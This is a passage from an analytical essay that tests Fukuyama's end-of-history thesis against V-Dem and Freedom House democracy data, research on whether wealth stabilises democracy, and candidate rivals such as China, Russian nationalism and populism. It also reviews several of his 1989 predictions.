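The most detailed figures come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to its data, which go back to 1789 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). The experts answer questions about each country, such as how much its government censors the press, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines their answers into a score for each country, with a margin of error.

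V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and has two components. The electoral component covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal component covers the limits that courts and the legislature place on the government, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

V-Dem's researchers also sort countries into four types. A liberal democracy does well on both components, while an electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker restraints on its government. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. A closed autocracy does not hold multiparty elections for its executive.

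Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group in Washington, uses a simpler method. Its analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100, and then rate it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House's latest ratings cover 194 countries and 13 territories, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The report Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

Both methods take a liberal idea of democracy for granted. One critic of the 2006 afterword, writing for openDemocracy, asked who decides the proper form and content of democracy. That is a good reason not to use the scores as proof that liberal democracy is the best system. They are still suitable for testing Fukuyama's predictions, because he meant much the same thing by "democracy".

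V-Dem's figures are also safely comparable only within a single edition of its report, because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the past. Democracy Without Borders gave the number of liberal democracies in the 2025 edition as 29. The figure in the 2026 edition is 31, although the United States dropped out of the group in between. This difference does not mean that liberal democracy grew.

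### More countries, but a smaller share of humanity

The figures below come from Nord and colleagues, except for those in the last row, which are Freedom House's.

| Measure | Earlier figures | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 20 in 1975; 45 in 2009 (the peak) | 31 |
| All democracies, liberal and electoral | 36 in 1975; 95 in 2016 (the peak) | 87 |
| Share of humanity in liberal democracies | 17% in 2005 | 7% |
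| Share of humanity in any democracy | 50% in 2005 | 26% |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 73 in 1992 (the peak); 27 in 2005 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 in 2005; 50 in 2021 (the peak) | 44 |
| Countries rated Free | About 60 in 1989; 90 in 2006, 2007 and 2012 (the peak) | 88 |

Three years after Fukuyama's essay, 73 countries were becoming more democratic, more than in any other year of the past half-century. Trembeczki (2015) tested the thesis against Freedom House's ratings in the Hungarian article *A „történelem vége”* and judged that it had held up well until 2002, because both the number and the share of free countries had grown. After that, the number of free countries stopped growing. It had reached 88 by 1998 and was 88 again in 2025.

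Whether the world is more democratic than it was in 1989 depends on how countries are weighted. If each country counts equally, the average score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen about 10 per cent from its 2012 peak to its 1995 level, still higher than when Fukuyama wrote. Weighted by territory, the average is back to its 1989 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen 30 per cent from its 2003 peak to its 1978 level. Weighted by the size of each country's economy, it is at its lowest in more than fifty years.

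Nord and colleagues prefer to count by population, because democracy is rule by the people and gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. This measure is also closest to Fukuyama's prediction that History would lead the greater part of humanity to liberal democracy. The share of people living in liberal democracies was never close to a majority. Even in 2005, after three decades of progress, it was about one in six.

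But counting by population makes the result depend on a few large countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. About four-fifths of that fall comes from India, which has about 1.4 billion people and which V-Dem reclassified as an electoral autocracy in 2017. The number living in liberal democracies fell from 1.2 billion in 2012 to 600 million, and more than half of that drop comes from the reclassification of the United States, which has 343 million people. Both reclassifications may well be right, but the totals alone don't show that most of each decline comes from one country.

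In the 2006 afterword, Fukuyama argued that Islam was no barrier to democracy, naming Indonesia, Turkey, Mali and Senegal as reasonably successful democracies and India as a democracy with a large Muslim minority. V-Dem now rates Indonesia, Turkey and India as electoral autocracies and Mali as a closed autocracy. Only Senegal is still a democracy, and it is on the list of countries becoming more autocratic. These changes show that being a working democracy in 2006 was a poor guide to a country's status twenty years later. They do not revive the argument that Islam is a barrier, since Hindu nationalists governed India during its decline and soldiers took over Mali.

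The best defence of the prediction is that democracy also retreated in the 1920s and 1930s, and again from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and both times it later spread further than before. Anyone who had rejected the thesis in 1940 would have been badly wrong. The present retreat may also turn out to be a temporary interruption in democracy's long-term spread.

Two recoveries are little evidence for a law, though, and the current retreat has already lasted longer than the earlier ones. The V-Dem report cites a 2026 article by Staffan Lindberg, the institute's founding director, who found this retreat worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. The number of countries in decline has fallen since 2021, but Nord and colleagues advise against reading much into that, because some declines ended only when the autocrats succeeded. Russia and Turkey, for example, dropped off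 the list after becoming stable autocracies.

In 2006 Fukuyama conceded that he lacked an explanation for such cases. He wrote that his book had not supplied a theory of political development independent of economics, and that scholars needed to explain the great deal of political decay in the previous generation. Without such a theory, he could describe the forces that push countries forward but could not say when the forces pushing them back would be stronger.

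### Have the experts become gloomier?

All of these scores rest on expert judgement, which can change even when the world does not. The American political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They used measures that required as little judgement as possible, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, how large their victories are, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. The global averages of these measures showed little sign that democracy had declined in the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts who kept hearing about a crisis of democracy might have begun to score countries more harshly.

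A group of V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen answered in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They pointed out that somebody still has to judge which facts to count and what they mean, and argued that these counts, many of which concern elections, miss much of what has been going wrong. A government that has taken over the television stations and the courts can win an election in which officials count every vote honestly. The researchers also checked whether their experts had grown harsher and found little evidence of it.

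A slight shift in the experts' mood could explain a good part of the 10 per cent fall in the average country's score, because that fall is small. It could not explain Hungary's loss of 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 1, and Little and Meng did not deny that particular countries had declined. Freedom House and V-Dem also partly agree on what has suffered most. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) reports that the worst losses over two decades are in media freedom, personal expression and due process. V-Dem finds that freedom of expression has declined in more countries than any other aspect of democracy. But both organisations rely on judgement, so experts who read the same newspapers could make the same mistake.

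Liberal democracy has stopped spreading whichever side is right, so the dispute matters less for Fukuyama than one might expect. It has either been retreating for well over a decade, if V-Dem is right, or levelled off at around its highest point ever, if Little and Meng are. Fukuyama would much prefer the second outcome.

### Do rich democracies last?

The evidence that rich democracies survive looks much stronger. The classic study is Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's *Modernization* (1997). Sociologists had long known that rich countries were more likely to be democracies, and most had assumed that growing rich made countries democratic. Przeworski and Limongi saw that the same pattern could arise in another way. Suppose that dictatorships fall for many reasons, such as a lost war or the death of a ruler, and are no more likely to fall in rich countries than in poor ones. New democracies,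 however, often collapse in poor countries but never in rich ones. After a century, nearly every rich country would be a democracy, even though wealth had not created any of them.

Przeworski and Limongi tested the two explanations on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They report that a country's level of development did not affect its chance of becoming a democracy, but affluence did make existing democracies more stable. They considered the collapse of democracies at middling incomes peculiar to the southern part of South America. In a later essay with data for 1946 to 1999, Przeworski stood by their conclusion.

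Fukuyama used about $6,000 a head as the income at which people begin to demand democracy, but Przeworski and Limongi found no such effect. Their findings still support his thesis almost as well. If democracies appear at random and never collapse once they are rich, their number will grow as the world gets richer. History would still have a direction, because countries could join the group of rich democracies but could not leave it.

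The argument then depends on whether democracies above a certain income really never fall. The richest country in which Przeworski and Limongi found that a democracy had fallen was Argentina, where the army took power in 1976. Its income per head in 1975 was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $18,000 today after adjusting for US inflation. Their study is usually quoted as finding that 32 democracies above that income lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown.

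### What 736 safe years can prove

Even a record like that is compatible with a good deal of risk, so it doesn't prove permanence. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, *p*, which is the chance that an order breaks down in a given year if it has lasted until then. If every year carries the same risk and the years are independent of one another, the chance of 736 years without a breakdown is (1 − *p*)^736.

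Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising, which by convention means that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^736 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.004, or 0.4 per cent a year. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at roughly 3/*n* when something has never happened in *n* trials, which here is 3 ÷ 736.

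At a risk of 0.4 per cent a year, a democracy's chance of at least one breakdown over a century is 1 − (0.996)^100, or about one in three. The evidence is therefore consistent with a third of rich democracies collapsing every hundred years, but also with none ever collapsing, since 0.4 per cent is the highest rate that fits the record well and the true rate may be far lower. To show that the risk over a century was below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 30,000 country-years without a breakdown, which 32 countries would take more than 900 years to accumulate.

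Even this calculation is too generous, for two reasons. One is that Przeworski and Limongi took the $6,055 threshold from their data. It was the highest income at which a democracy had fallen, so none in the data could have fallen above it. The absence of failures above the threshold would be stronger evidence if they had set it in advance.

The more serious problem is that the years are not independent. Most of the 736 years belonged to members of one alliance under American protection, in the same four decades of unusually fast growth. Dozens of countries give dozens of separate tests of a danger particular to each, such as a bad constitution. But a great war or the loss of their protector would hit them all together, so for that kind of danger, forty years in thirty-two countries amount to only forty years of evidence. By the rule of three, the risk could then be as high as 7.5 per cent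 a year, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the record.

### Does wealth cause democracy?

Rich democracies might also survive for some reason other than their wealth. In *Income and Democracy*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) noted that wealth and democracy might be linked because democracy makes countries rich, or because a third factor, such as a country's early history, produced both.

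Acemoglu and his colleagues tried to rule these out by comparing each country with itself over time. Countries that grew faster than others between 1960 and 2000 did not become more democratic than the others did, although they should have if wealth promotes democracy. The economists also looked at changes in income that politics was unlikely to have caused, such as those due to booms among a country's trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy. They concluded that events several centuries ago had set some societies on a path towards both wealth and democracy, and others towards neither. In a companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, they added that high incomes do not prevent democracies from collapsing either, once one allows for these lasting differences between countries.

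If this is right, economic development, the first of Fukuyama's two drivers of history, does not push countries toward democracy as he thought. South Korea and Taiwan would have become democracies for reasons specific to them, and there would be no reason to expect another dictatorship to follow them merely because its people have grown rich.

Other researchers think the forty years that Acemoglu and his colleagues studied were too short a period to test the idea. Most rich countries were already democracies in 1960 and could hardly become more so, however fast they grew. Carles Boix, in *Democracy, Development and the International System*, went back to the nineteenth century and argued that development both brings democracy about and stabilises it, though he found that the effect depends on which great powers dominate the world at the time. Przeworski and Limongi had counted every country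 as either a democracy or a dictatorship. When Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2004), in *Democratic Transitions*, added a middle group of partial democracies and used more data, the old idea that wealth promotes democracy held up well.

Boix's work seems the most relevant, because Fukuyama's claim is about the very long run, but it only partly supports that claim. If wealth leads to democracy mainly while democracies are the leading powers, then the trend Fukuyama noticed in 1989 owed something to American strength and could weaken as the balance of power shifts.

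Denmark is likely to remain a democracy whether its wealth or some older feature of Danish society protects it, so the cause may not matter much for countries that are already rich and democratic. It matters a great deal for countries that have become rich only recently, because Fukuyama expected their wealth to change them.

### Hungary and the United States

Until recently, the only examples of rich countries losing their democracies were borderline cases. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used historical data to conclude that breakdown was very unlikely in a democracy as rich and as old as the United States. He found that most of the countries in trouble were poorer or had become democracies only recently. South Korea's democracy has since proved resilient. When its president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament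 and the public defeated him.

Nord and colleagues find that 28 of the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic were democracies when their decline began, and that 15 of those 28 are no longer democracies. These figures exaggerate the danger, because countries that recover, such as South Korea, leave the list. But the 15 include Hungary and Mexico, which both had incomes well above Argentina's 1975 level.

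Hungary is the clearest case of democratic decline in a country thought rich enough to be safe from it. When voters put Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, into office in 2010, Hungary belonged to the European Union and counted as a liberal democracy. Over the following years, Orbán weakened the institutions that could restrain him, made elections less fair and limited what journalists could report. V-Dem has rated Hungary an electoral autocracy since 2018, and no other country now in decline has fallen further on the Liberal Democracy Index.

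Then Orbán lost the election of April 2026. Przeworski has long defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. By that definition, Hungary may have been a democracy all along, though a badly damaged one, and its sixteen years under Orbán would count toward the record of rich democracies that did not fall. But Orbán's defeat does not prove that nothing had been wrong. V-Dem's rating could still be right, because an opposition can win an unfair election. A government that gives itself a ten-point advantage will still lose if it would have trailed by twelve in a fair contest.

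Orbán's defeat matters more to Fukuyama's prediction than the label does. He had sixteen years to entrench himself, and Hungarians still voted him out. It is unclear whether they will also recover what he took away. Polish voters removed a similar government in 2023, but two years later the country still scored lower than it had in 2015, because its new leaders found some of the old government's changes hard to undo.

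The United States would be a far more important exception, and the two main indices disagree about how far it has declined. Nord and colleagues put its score at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025, the same level as in 1965. In the last year alone the score fell by 24 per cent, and the country dropped from 20th place in the world to 51st. The steepest decline was in legislative limits on the executive, where the score fell from 0.86 to 0.61. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the president. For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem does not classify the country as a liberal democracy, although its score is within the margin of error of the threshold.

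Freedom House also gave the United States its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002. But 2025 accounted for only 3 of the 12 points the country lost over two decades, under presidents of both parties. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reported that the country still counts as Free, with 81 points, the same as South Africa.

Freedom House's score for the United States fell 3 points out of 100, while V-Dem's fell 18 in the same year. Part of the gap comes from the design of the two scales. V-Dem gives much more weight to whether courts and legislatures restrain the executive, while Freedom House spreads its points over many freedoms, most of which Americans still have. Part of the gap may also come from the experts' gloom. If Little and Meng are right that gloom affects the scores, the effect should appear first in the United States, the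 country the experts read about most.

By Przeworski's standard, American democracy would have broken down if its elections had stopped being free, and neither organisation thinks they have. But V-Dem's researchers reassess elections only in election years, so their figures for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote, which they considered free and fair. The congressional elections of November 2026 will provide the first real evidence of whether the decline has affected elections.

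## Has a serious rival to liberal democracy appeared?

A country can lose its liberal democracy without anybody having found a better way to govern. The losses of the past twenty years count against Fukuyama's prediction that liberal democracy would spread, but unless a rival doctrine caused them, they don't count against his claim that liberal democracy rests on the best principle.

### What a rival has to be

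Fukuyama counts an ideology as a serious rival to liberal democracy only if it offers a general account of how people should organise society, claims that this account holds for people everywhere, and has an important state or movement behind it. In the 2006 afterword, he explained that communism had been a severe challenge because it was "both globally appealing and linked to a powerful modern state".

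Fukuyama was less strict with fascism. A doctrine that exalts one nation cannot win over the whole world the way Marxism hoped to. In a note to the RAND version of his essay, he addressed this problem by counting an ultranationalist movement as fascist if it believed in its right to rule other peoples. He added that "the structure of the doctrine can be transferred from country to country". By this test, Imperial Japan was fascist, but Augusto Pinochet's Chile was not.

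The four main candidates today are political Islam, the Chinese system, Russian nationalism and populist nationalism. The looser test matters because the last two are also doctrines about particular nations.

### Political Islam

Political Islam easily meets the first part of the test. Its followers want God's law to govern the state, and anyone can convert.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised a problem for Fukuyama, because several of the hijackers had lived and studied in the West and loathed it. In a 2002 essay reprinted in *Francis Fukuyama and History’s End*, he called the attacks "a desperate backlash against the modern world". By 2006 he was arguing that radical Islamists had taken many of their ideas about revolution and violence from European fascists and communists. He thought that, like the anarchists and Bolsheviks before them, they found recruits among people who had lost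 a traditional identity and felt alienated from modern society.

This may explain why people join, but it is not very reassuring, because the Bolsheviks were also a product of modernisation and their party ruled Russia for seventy years.

Fukuyama's better argument was that Islamists had come to power in Iran, Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and Sudan, and none of these countries had an economic or social record that others would envy. Later events have mostly supported him. Islamic State declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014 and attracted tens of thousands of foreign volunteers, but it lost its last territory there in 2019. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 and then barred girls from secondary school, and no other government has taken them as a model. Iran's clerics have ruled since 1979, but alongside an elected president and parliament, which is some sign that God's law alone did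 not seem enough to make their rule legitimate.

### The clash of civilizations

Many people thought the attacks had proved Samuel Huntington right. In a 1993 article and a 1996 book, he had predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations, such as the Western, the Islamic and the Chinese. He believed that Western political institutions grew out of Western Christian culture and would not take root outside it.

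Huntington's theory does not provide a rival in Fukuyama's sense. If the theory is true, no political doctrine suits everyone. Liberal democracy would then never face a universal competitor, but it would not be universal either, and could at most be the final form of government for the West.

In the 2006 afterword, Fukuyama agreed with Huntington that culture would always matter in politics and that nobody wanted a uniform world culture. They disagreed about whether Enlightenment values could apply to everyone, as Hegel and Marx had assumed, or only within one culture, a view closer to that of Nietzsche and Heidegger. Fukuyama replied mainly with his comparison of democracy to the scientific method. In the 2002 essay, he had also said he expected societies to converge first in their economies, then in their politics, and last and least in their cultures.

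Taiwan is better evidence than the comparison with science. Most of its people share the cultural heritage of mainland China, and they have elected their presidents freely since 1996. Chinese culture therefore does not rule out liberal democracy. This single case refutes the claim that Western institutions never take root elsewhere, though it cannot show that culture makes no difference.

The war in Ukraine also fits poorly with Huntington's theory. The economist Sergei Guriev (2022) observed that Russia was trying to destroy a country whose people were close to its own in ethnicity, language and religion. In his view, the two sides were fighting mainly over political systems.

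### China

The Chinese system has the powerful state that political Islam lacks, but its claim to be universal is much weaker.

Fukuyama has taken China more seriously than any other candidate. In an exchange with Yoshikazu Kato of the Asia Global Institute in Hong Kong, he called China "the most important challenge to the idea of the end of history", because its authoritarian government had mastered economic modernisation. He told Wang, in *An interview with Francis Fukuyama pt2*, that for thirty years he had argued that "the only plausible alternative is China". His earlier writing only partly supports that claim. In the 1989 essay, he wrote that China could no longer "act as a beacon for illiberal forces around the world". He came closer to his later view in 1992, when he treated Asian societies that combined markets with paternalistic rule as the most serious remaining challenge.

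China's leaders believe in strong central government and look down on democracy as weak, according to the American foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan (2008) in *Ideology's Rude Return*. He rejects the view that they are pragmatists who no longer believe in anything. But they have been ambivalent about recommending their system to others. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told his party's congress that China offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. Less than two months later, he told foreign party leaders that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it.

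In 2021 the Chinese government published a paper describing its system as a democracy that works. This fits Fukuyama's 1992 prediction that even non-democrats would have to justify themselves in democratic language. A government confident that it had found a better principle than democracy would have less reason to call its system democratic.

Few countries have adopted the Chinese system. Vietnam and Laos also combine a ruling communist party with a market economy, but communists already governed both in the 1980s. Other governments have copied parts of the Chinese system, such as its methods of surveillance and internet censorship. Democracy Digest's *China Model can rival liberal democracy if…* reports that Fukuyama doubts others could reproduce the whole system, because it depends on a disciplined party, promotion by merit and a respect for education that most countries lack. If he is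 right, China could outperform the democracies for decades without becoming a model for the world.

China's economic record is the strongest evidence against Fukuyama. He expected people to want a say in politics once income reached $6,000 a head, which is a little under $10,000 in today's money. China's income per head is about $13,000, yet Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022.

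Fukuyama doubts that the system can last mainly because of what he calls the bad emperor problem. A government with no checks on its ruler may do very well under a good one, but it has no remedy for a bad one. When Kato asked whether the party could solve this by holding its leaders to account internally, Fukuyama answered that somebody would still have to check the party. He also told The Stanford Daily, in *Francis Fukuyama*, that the Chinese model was unsustainable in the long run. But he doubted that the regime would change fundamentally when he spoke to The China Project for *Francis Fukuyama on the risky path Xi Jinping chose for China* in late 2022, just after protests had pushed the government into lifting its Covid lockdowns and some protesters had called for democracy.

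He could be right both times, because a system that cannot last forever may still last a long time, but he again set no date.

### Did authoritarian capitalism lose by accident?

Germany and Japan had also combined capitalism with authoritarian rule, and Fukuyama treated their defeat in 1945 as the defeat of an idea. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), Azar Gat argued that their ideas had little to do with why they lost.

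Gat began by disputing that the democracies had any built-in advantage in the two world wars. In the First World War, Germany committed its resources as effectively as its democratic enemies did. In the Second World War, it mobilised too slowly at first, but after 1942 it caught up with and even surpassed the democracies in the share of its economy devoted to the war. Fascism also inspired people at least as much as democracy did. Germany and Japan lost because they were medium-sized countries fighting a much larger coalition.

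The United States was the decisive member of that coalition, and throughout the century it was more powerful than the next two strongest states combined. Gat granted that liberal institutions helped make it rich and attractive to immigrants. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similar institutions without becoming great powers, so he attributed much of American power to a vast, fertile and thinly populated territory. He thought the democracies might well have lost without the United States.

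The Soviet Union, by contrast, was like China in having the size to compete, but it failed because its planned economy could not cope with the later stages of development. Its fall is therefore good evidence against central planning but provides little evidence about dictatorships with market economies.

Fukuyama's supporters could point out that such dictatorships often became democracies as they grew richer, as Spain and South Korea did. Gat replied that these countries were too small to develop independently. After 1945, any country that chose capitalism over communism had only the American camp to join and only democracies to imitate. In his view, China was the first authoritarian capitalist state since the war large enough to resist that pressure, and so the first real test of whether such states become democracies as they grow richer.

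Gat's argument is a stronger objection to Fukuyama's thesis when combined with Fukuyama's own view that fascism lost its appeal because it failed. If fascism failed largely because Germany was too small, its loss of appeal was partly an accident, and a large, successful authoritarian state could make something like it respectable again.

The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argued in *The myth of the autocratic revival* (2009) that the Axis powers lost in part because they were dictatorships. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union and then declared war on the United States, and nobody in his government could stop him. He also delayed full mobilisation because he feared popular discontent. In Japan, the army and navy ran separate and incompatible systems of production.

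Deudney and Ikenberry also thought capitalism and autocracy would conflict in China. A growing middle class would want a say in government, businesses would need independent courts to enforce their contracts, and a complex economy would produce too many competing interests for one party to represent. Autocrats would keep making mistakes because people were afraid to tell them the truth, as when Chinese officials concealed the SARS outbreak of 2003.

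They were right that Germany's defeat was not just bad luck. Germany was too small to defeat its enemies, but Hitler had chosen to fight the two largest. The Soviet case supports Gat, though. Stalin made terrible mistakes in 1941, and his country survived them largely because it was so big. A dictator's errors may do just as much damage in a large country, but a large country can survive more of them, and China is much larger than Germany was.

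Deudney and Ikenberry's expectations about politics have fared badly so far. In 2009 they wrote that the foundations for political liberalisation were reaching a critical mass in China, and that China and Russia were more liberal and democratic than they had ever been. Since then, both governments have become more repressive. Deudney and Ikenberry did say that the theory set no timetable, which protects them from refutation but makes their forecast less useful.

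Gat has not been proved right either. He wrote that it would be a long time before China was rich enough to test whether an authoritarian state can run an advanced capitalist economy. Chinese firms now lead the world in batteries and electric cars, so the view that such states can only imitate looks wrong. But China's income per head is still less than a fifth of America's at market exchange rates.

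### Russia, and Fukuyama's defence of October 2022

Russian nationalism is a weaker candidate because so much of it concerns Russia alone. In 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Nobody outside the region could adopt that as a political programme. Putin also presents Russia as the defender of traditional values against a decadent West. This has won him admirers abroad, but it is not a plan of government, and other rulers have mostly copied specific measures. Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, for example, passed laws in 2024 that resemble Russia's restrictions on organisations with foreign funding.

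However, Russia comes close to qualifying under the looser test. Its government claims a right to rule another people and has gone to war to enforce that claim.

Russia has had poor results in Ukraine. It failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and at the end of 2025, after enormous losses, it held only about a fifth of the country. At first, the invasion seemed to shake Fukuyama's confidence. The headline of his March interview with Gibson (2022), *We could be facing the end of “the end of history”*, presents him as warning that his most famous idea might be obsolete.

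By October he was much more confident. In an essay for *The Atlantic* titled "More Proof That This Really Is the End of History", Fukuyama argued that the strong authoritarian states had two weaknesses. When one person holds so much power, bad decisions are almost certain in the long run. Because citizens have no part in public debate and cannot hold the leader to account, their support for him is shallow and may vanish suddenly. He admitted that progress had never been steady, but said liberal democracy kept coming back "because the alternatives are so bad".

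Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's long lockdowns were bad decisions by authoritarian governments. But a fair comparison would also count the bad decisions of democracies, and the American invasion of Iraq would be high on that list.

There is less evidence that support for these leaders is shallow. Guriev thought in December 2022 that the war had sharply reduced the life expectancy of Putin's regime. Three years later Putin and Xi were both still in power, and V-Dem's researchers counted Russia among the stable autocracies. Shallow support is hard to detect until it disappears, so the two leaders' survival does not refute Fukuyama, but it also does not provide the proof he promised in his title.

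Fukuyama ended his essay by saying that liberal democracy would not make a comeback unless people were willing to fight for it, and that many who grew up with it took it for granted. In *Yes, History Goes Barrelling Along*, the economist Brad DeLong (2022) wrote that this sounded like the old theory that governments move in a cycle, with democracy decaying into tyranny and later returning. He thought that nobody who had reached the end of history would need to write such an essay.

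DeLong's objection counts against the claim that liberal democracy is permanent, but not against the claim that it is the best system, because the best system could still need defending. If liberal democracy can still be displaced, though, "end" can mean only that the search for a better system is over.

### Populist nationalism

Fukuyama made one large exception to his optimism in the *Atlantic* essay. He wrote that Donald Trump's followers had taken over the Republican Party and that about a third of American voters believed the false story that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election. He correctly expected Trump's followers to win the House of Representatives that November, and he thought they might win the presidency in 2024, which they also did.

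Populist nationalists generally claim to speak for a nation's real people against a corrupt elite and outsiders. They accept elections, but they resent the courts, journalists and officials who limit what an elected leader can do. Viktor Orbán set out a theory of this politics in 2014, when he said he was building an "illiberal state" in Hungary and named Singapore, China, India, Turkey and Russia as successful countries that were not liberal democracies.

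Populist nationalism is about a particular nation, so it cannot be universal in the way that Marxism was. But anyone can adapt it by changing the name of the nation, and many politicians have. Eaton (2018), in *Francis Fukuyama interview*, described an "Illiberal International" advancing from the United States to Turkey, Poland, Hungary and Italy. Fukuyama counted fascism as transferable, and by the same standard populist nationalism is too. Unlike political Islam, it also has an important power behind it, since its supporters have twice elected an American president. *Francis Fukuyama and History's End* describes Fukuyama's growing attention to populism in later years, and *Boredom at the End of History* calls its rise in older democracies the most ominous part of the worldwide retreat from democracy.

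It is hard to say whether populism is a different principle of government. In his 1992 book, Fukuyama claimed both that no universal ideology could challenge liberal democracy and that the sovereignty of the people was the only universal principle of legitimacy left. Populists agree with the second claim and use it against the first. If the people are sovereign, they ask, why should unelected judges be able to overrule them? Liberals answer that a majority can also oppress people, including some who may be in the next majority. But the populist argument shows that liberal democracy's own democratic principle can be used to argue against its liberal limits on the majority.

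That makes populist nationalism the most serious threat of the four, though it offers little as an alternative. Its leaders propose no distinctive economic system and no new account of who should rule. Orbán had longer than almost anyone to show what an illiberal state could achieve, and Hungarian voters removed him in April 2026. Even *The Liberal Discontents of Francis Fukuyama*, The Nation's hostile review of one of his later books, concedes that no ideology has arisen to challenge liberalism. That still seems right if a rival must claim to be better than democracy, but it is wrong if a rival need only persuade citizens of powerful democracies to give up the liberal part.

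### Five statements from 1989

The essay also made narrower judgements about particular countries and ideas, many of which are easier to check than the thesis. The quotations below are from the version in *The National Interest*.

| What Fukuyama wrote | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Once it passed from China and the Soviet Union, Marxism-Leninism would face "its death as a living ideology of world historical significance" | The Soviet Union dissolved and few movements abroad now seek revolution on its model; China's ruling party still professes the doctrine and Xi has promoted its study | Mostly right |
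| Students returning from the West would hardly be "content for China to be the only country in Asia unaffected" by democratisation | Far more students went abroad and returned than he imagined; they have not brought about political reform, though fear may hide what they want | Wrong so far |
| "The new China far more resembles Gaullist France than pre-World War I Germany" | China has fought no major war since 1979, but it has built military bases on disputed reefs, greatly enlarged its navy and threatened Taiwan | Reasonable in 1989, poor now |
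| Since Hitler's defeat, "the legitimacy of any kind of territorial aggrandizement has been thoroughly discredited" | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022; 143 states voted at the United Nations to condemn the later annexations; in 2025 Trump would not rule out taking Greenland by force | Right about most governments, wrong about some powerful ones |
| In Russia, "the fascist alternative is not one that has played itself out entirely there" | An expansionist nationalist government invaded Ukraine; scholars disagree about whether to call it fascist | Right as a warning |

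Fukuyama compared China to France under Charles de Gaulle, which was proud and often difficult with its allies but did not threaten its neighbours. He expected China to be assertive in the same harmless way. He noted that it no longer sponsored Maoist rebels or sought influence in distant African countries, though it has since become one of Africa's largest lenders.

Five statements are too few for an average score to mean much, but in both mistakes about China, Fukuyama expected economic reform to soften the state, first at home and then abroad. He did better on Russia, where he paid attention to what nationalists believed. Menand makes a similar contrast between Europe, where events mostly followed Fukuyama's forecast, and Asia, where they did not.

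Fukuyama remained confident about political change in China when he revised his text for publication. In the RAND version of February 1989, he mentioned the student demonstrations of December 1986 and called them only the beginning of what would "inevitably be mounting pressure" for political change. The published version keeps the word "inevitably" and adds the demonstrations that followed the death of the reformer Hu Yaobang in April 1989, so he revised the passage that spring, shortly before the army crushed the movement.

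### Trade with China

Two American administrations acted partly because they expected democracy to spread. In 2000 Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, so its exports would no longer depend on a yearly review. China joined the World Trade Organization the next year.

There is good evidence that leaders of both American parties expected trade to encourage political reform in China. In a speech at Johns Hopkins University in March 2000, President Bill Clinton argued that as China opened its economy, its people would demand a greater say. He added that joining the World Trade Organization would not guarantee reform but would make China face the choice sooner. George W. Bush had made much the same case as a presidential candidate in 1999, saying that time was on America's side if it traded freely with China. Kagan's *The End of the End of History* later described a general belief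 that it was better to draw autocracies into the world economy than to confront them, and to trust human progress to reform them.

These statements do not show how much the expectation mattered. American companies wanted to sell to more than a billion people, and China was making most of the trade concessions. Clinton might have signed the same law even if he had expected no political change. Talk of democracy was also a useful answer to critics who objected to rewarding a dictatorship.

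They also don't show that anyone got the idea from Fukuyama. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset had drawn attention to the link between wealth and democracy in 1959, and Fukuyama credits him with it. Officials had also just watched South Korea and Taiwan grow rich and then hold free elections. To show that Fukuyama made a difference, a historian would need to find officials who changed their minds after reading him, or who relied on his argument when deciding what to do. Charles Powell's memo to Margaret Thatcher proves that the essay reached at least one head of government, but not that she acted on it.

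It is fair to say only that Fukuyama gave a respectable theory to people who already had reasons to believe it. The trade policy did fit his theory of how prosperity leads to democracy.

### The invasion of Iraq

The Iraq war fits the theory much less well. Bush's main public reason for invading in 2003 was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. But in a speech a few weeks before the invasion, he also argued that a free Iraq would be an inspiring example to the rest of the region. His administration had declared at the start of its 2002 national security strategy that the struggles of the twentieth century had left a "single sustainable model for national success", consisting of freedom, democracy and free enterprise.

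That sentence sounds much like Fukuyama and is good evidence that the administration shared his conclusion. It is not evidence that his book led to the war, because the conclusion was common by 2002 and does not specify what a government should do about it. Someone who thinks democracy grows slowly out of education and prosperity has more reason to wait than to invade.

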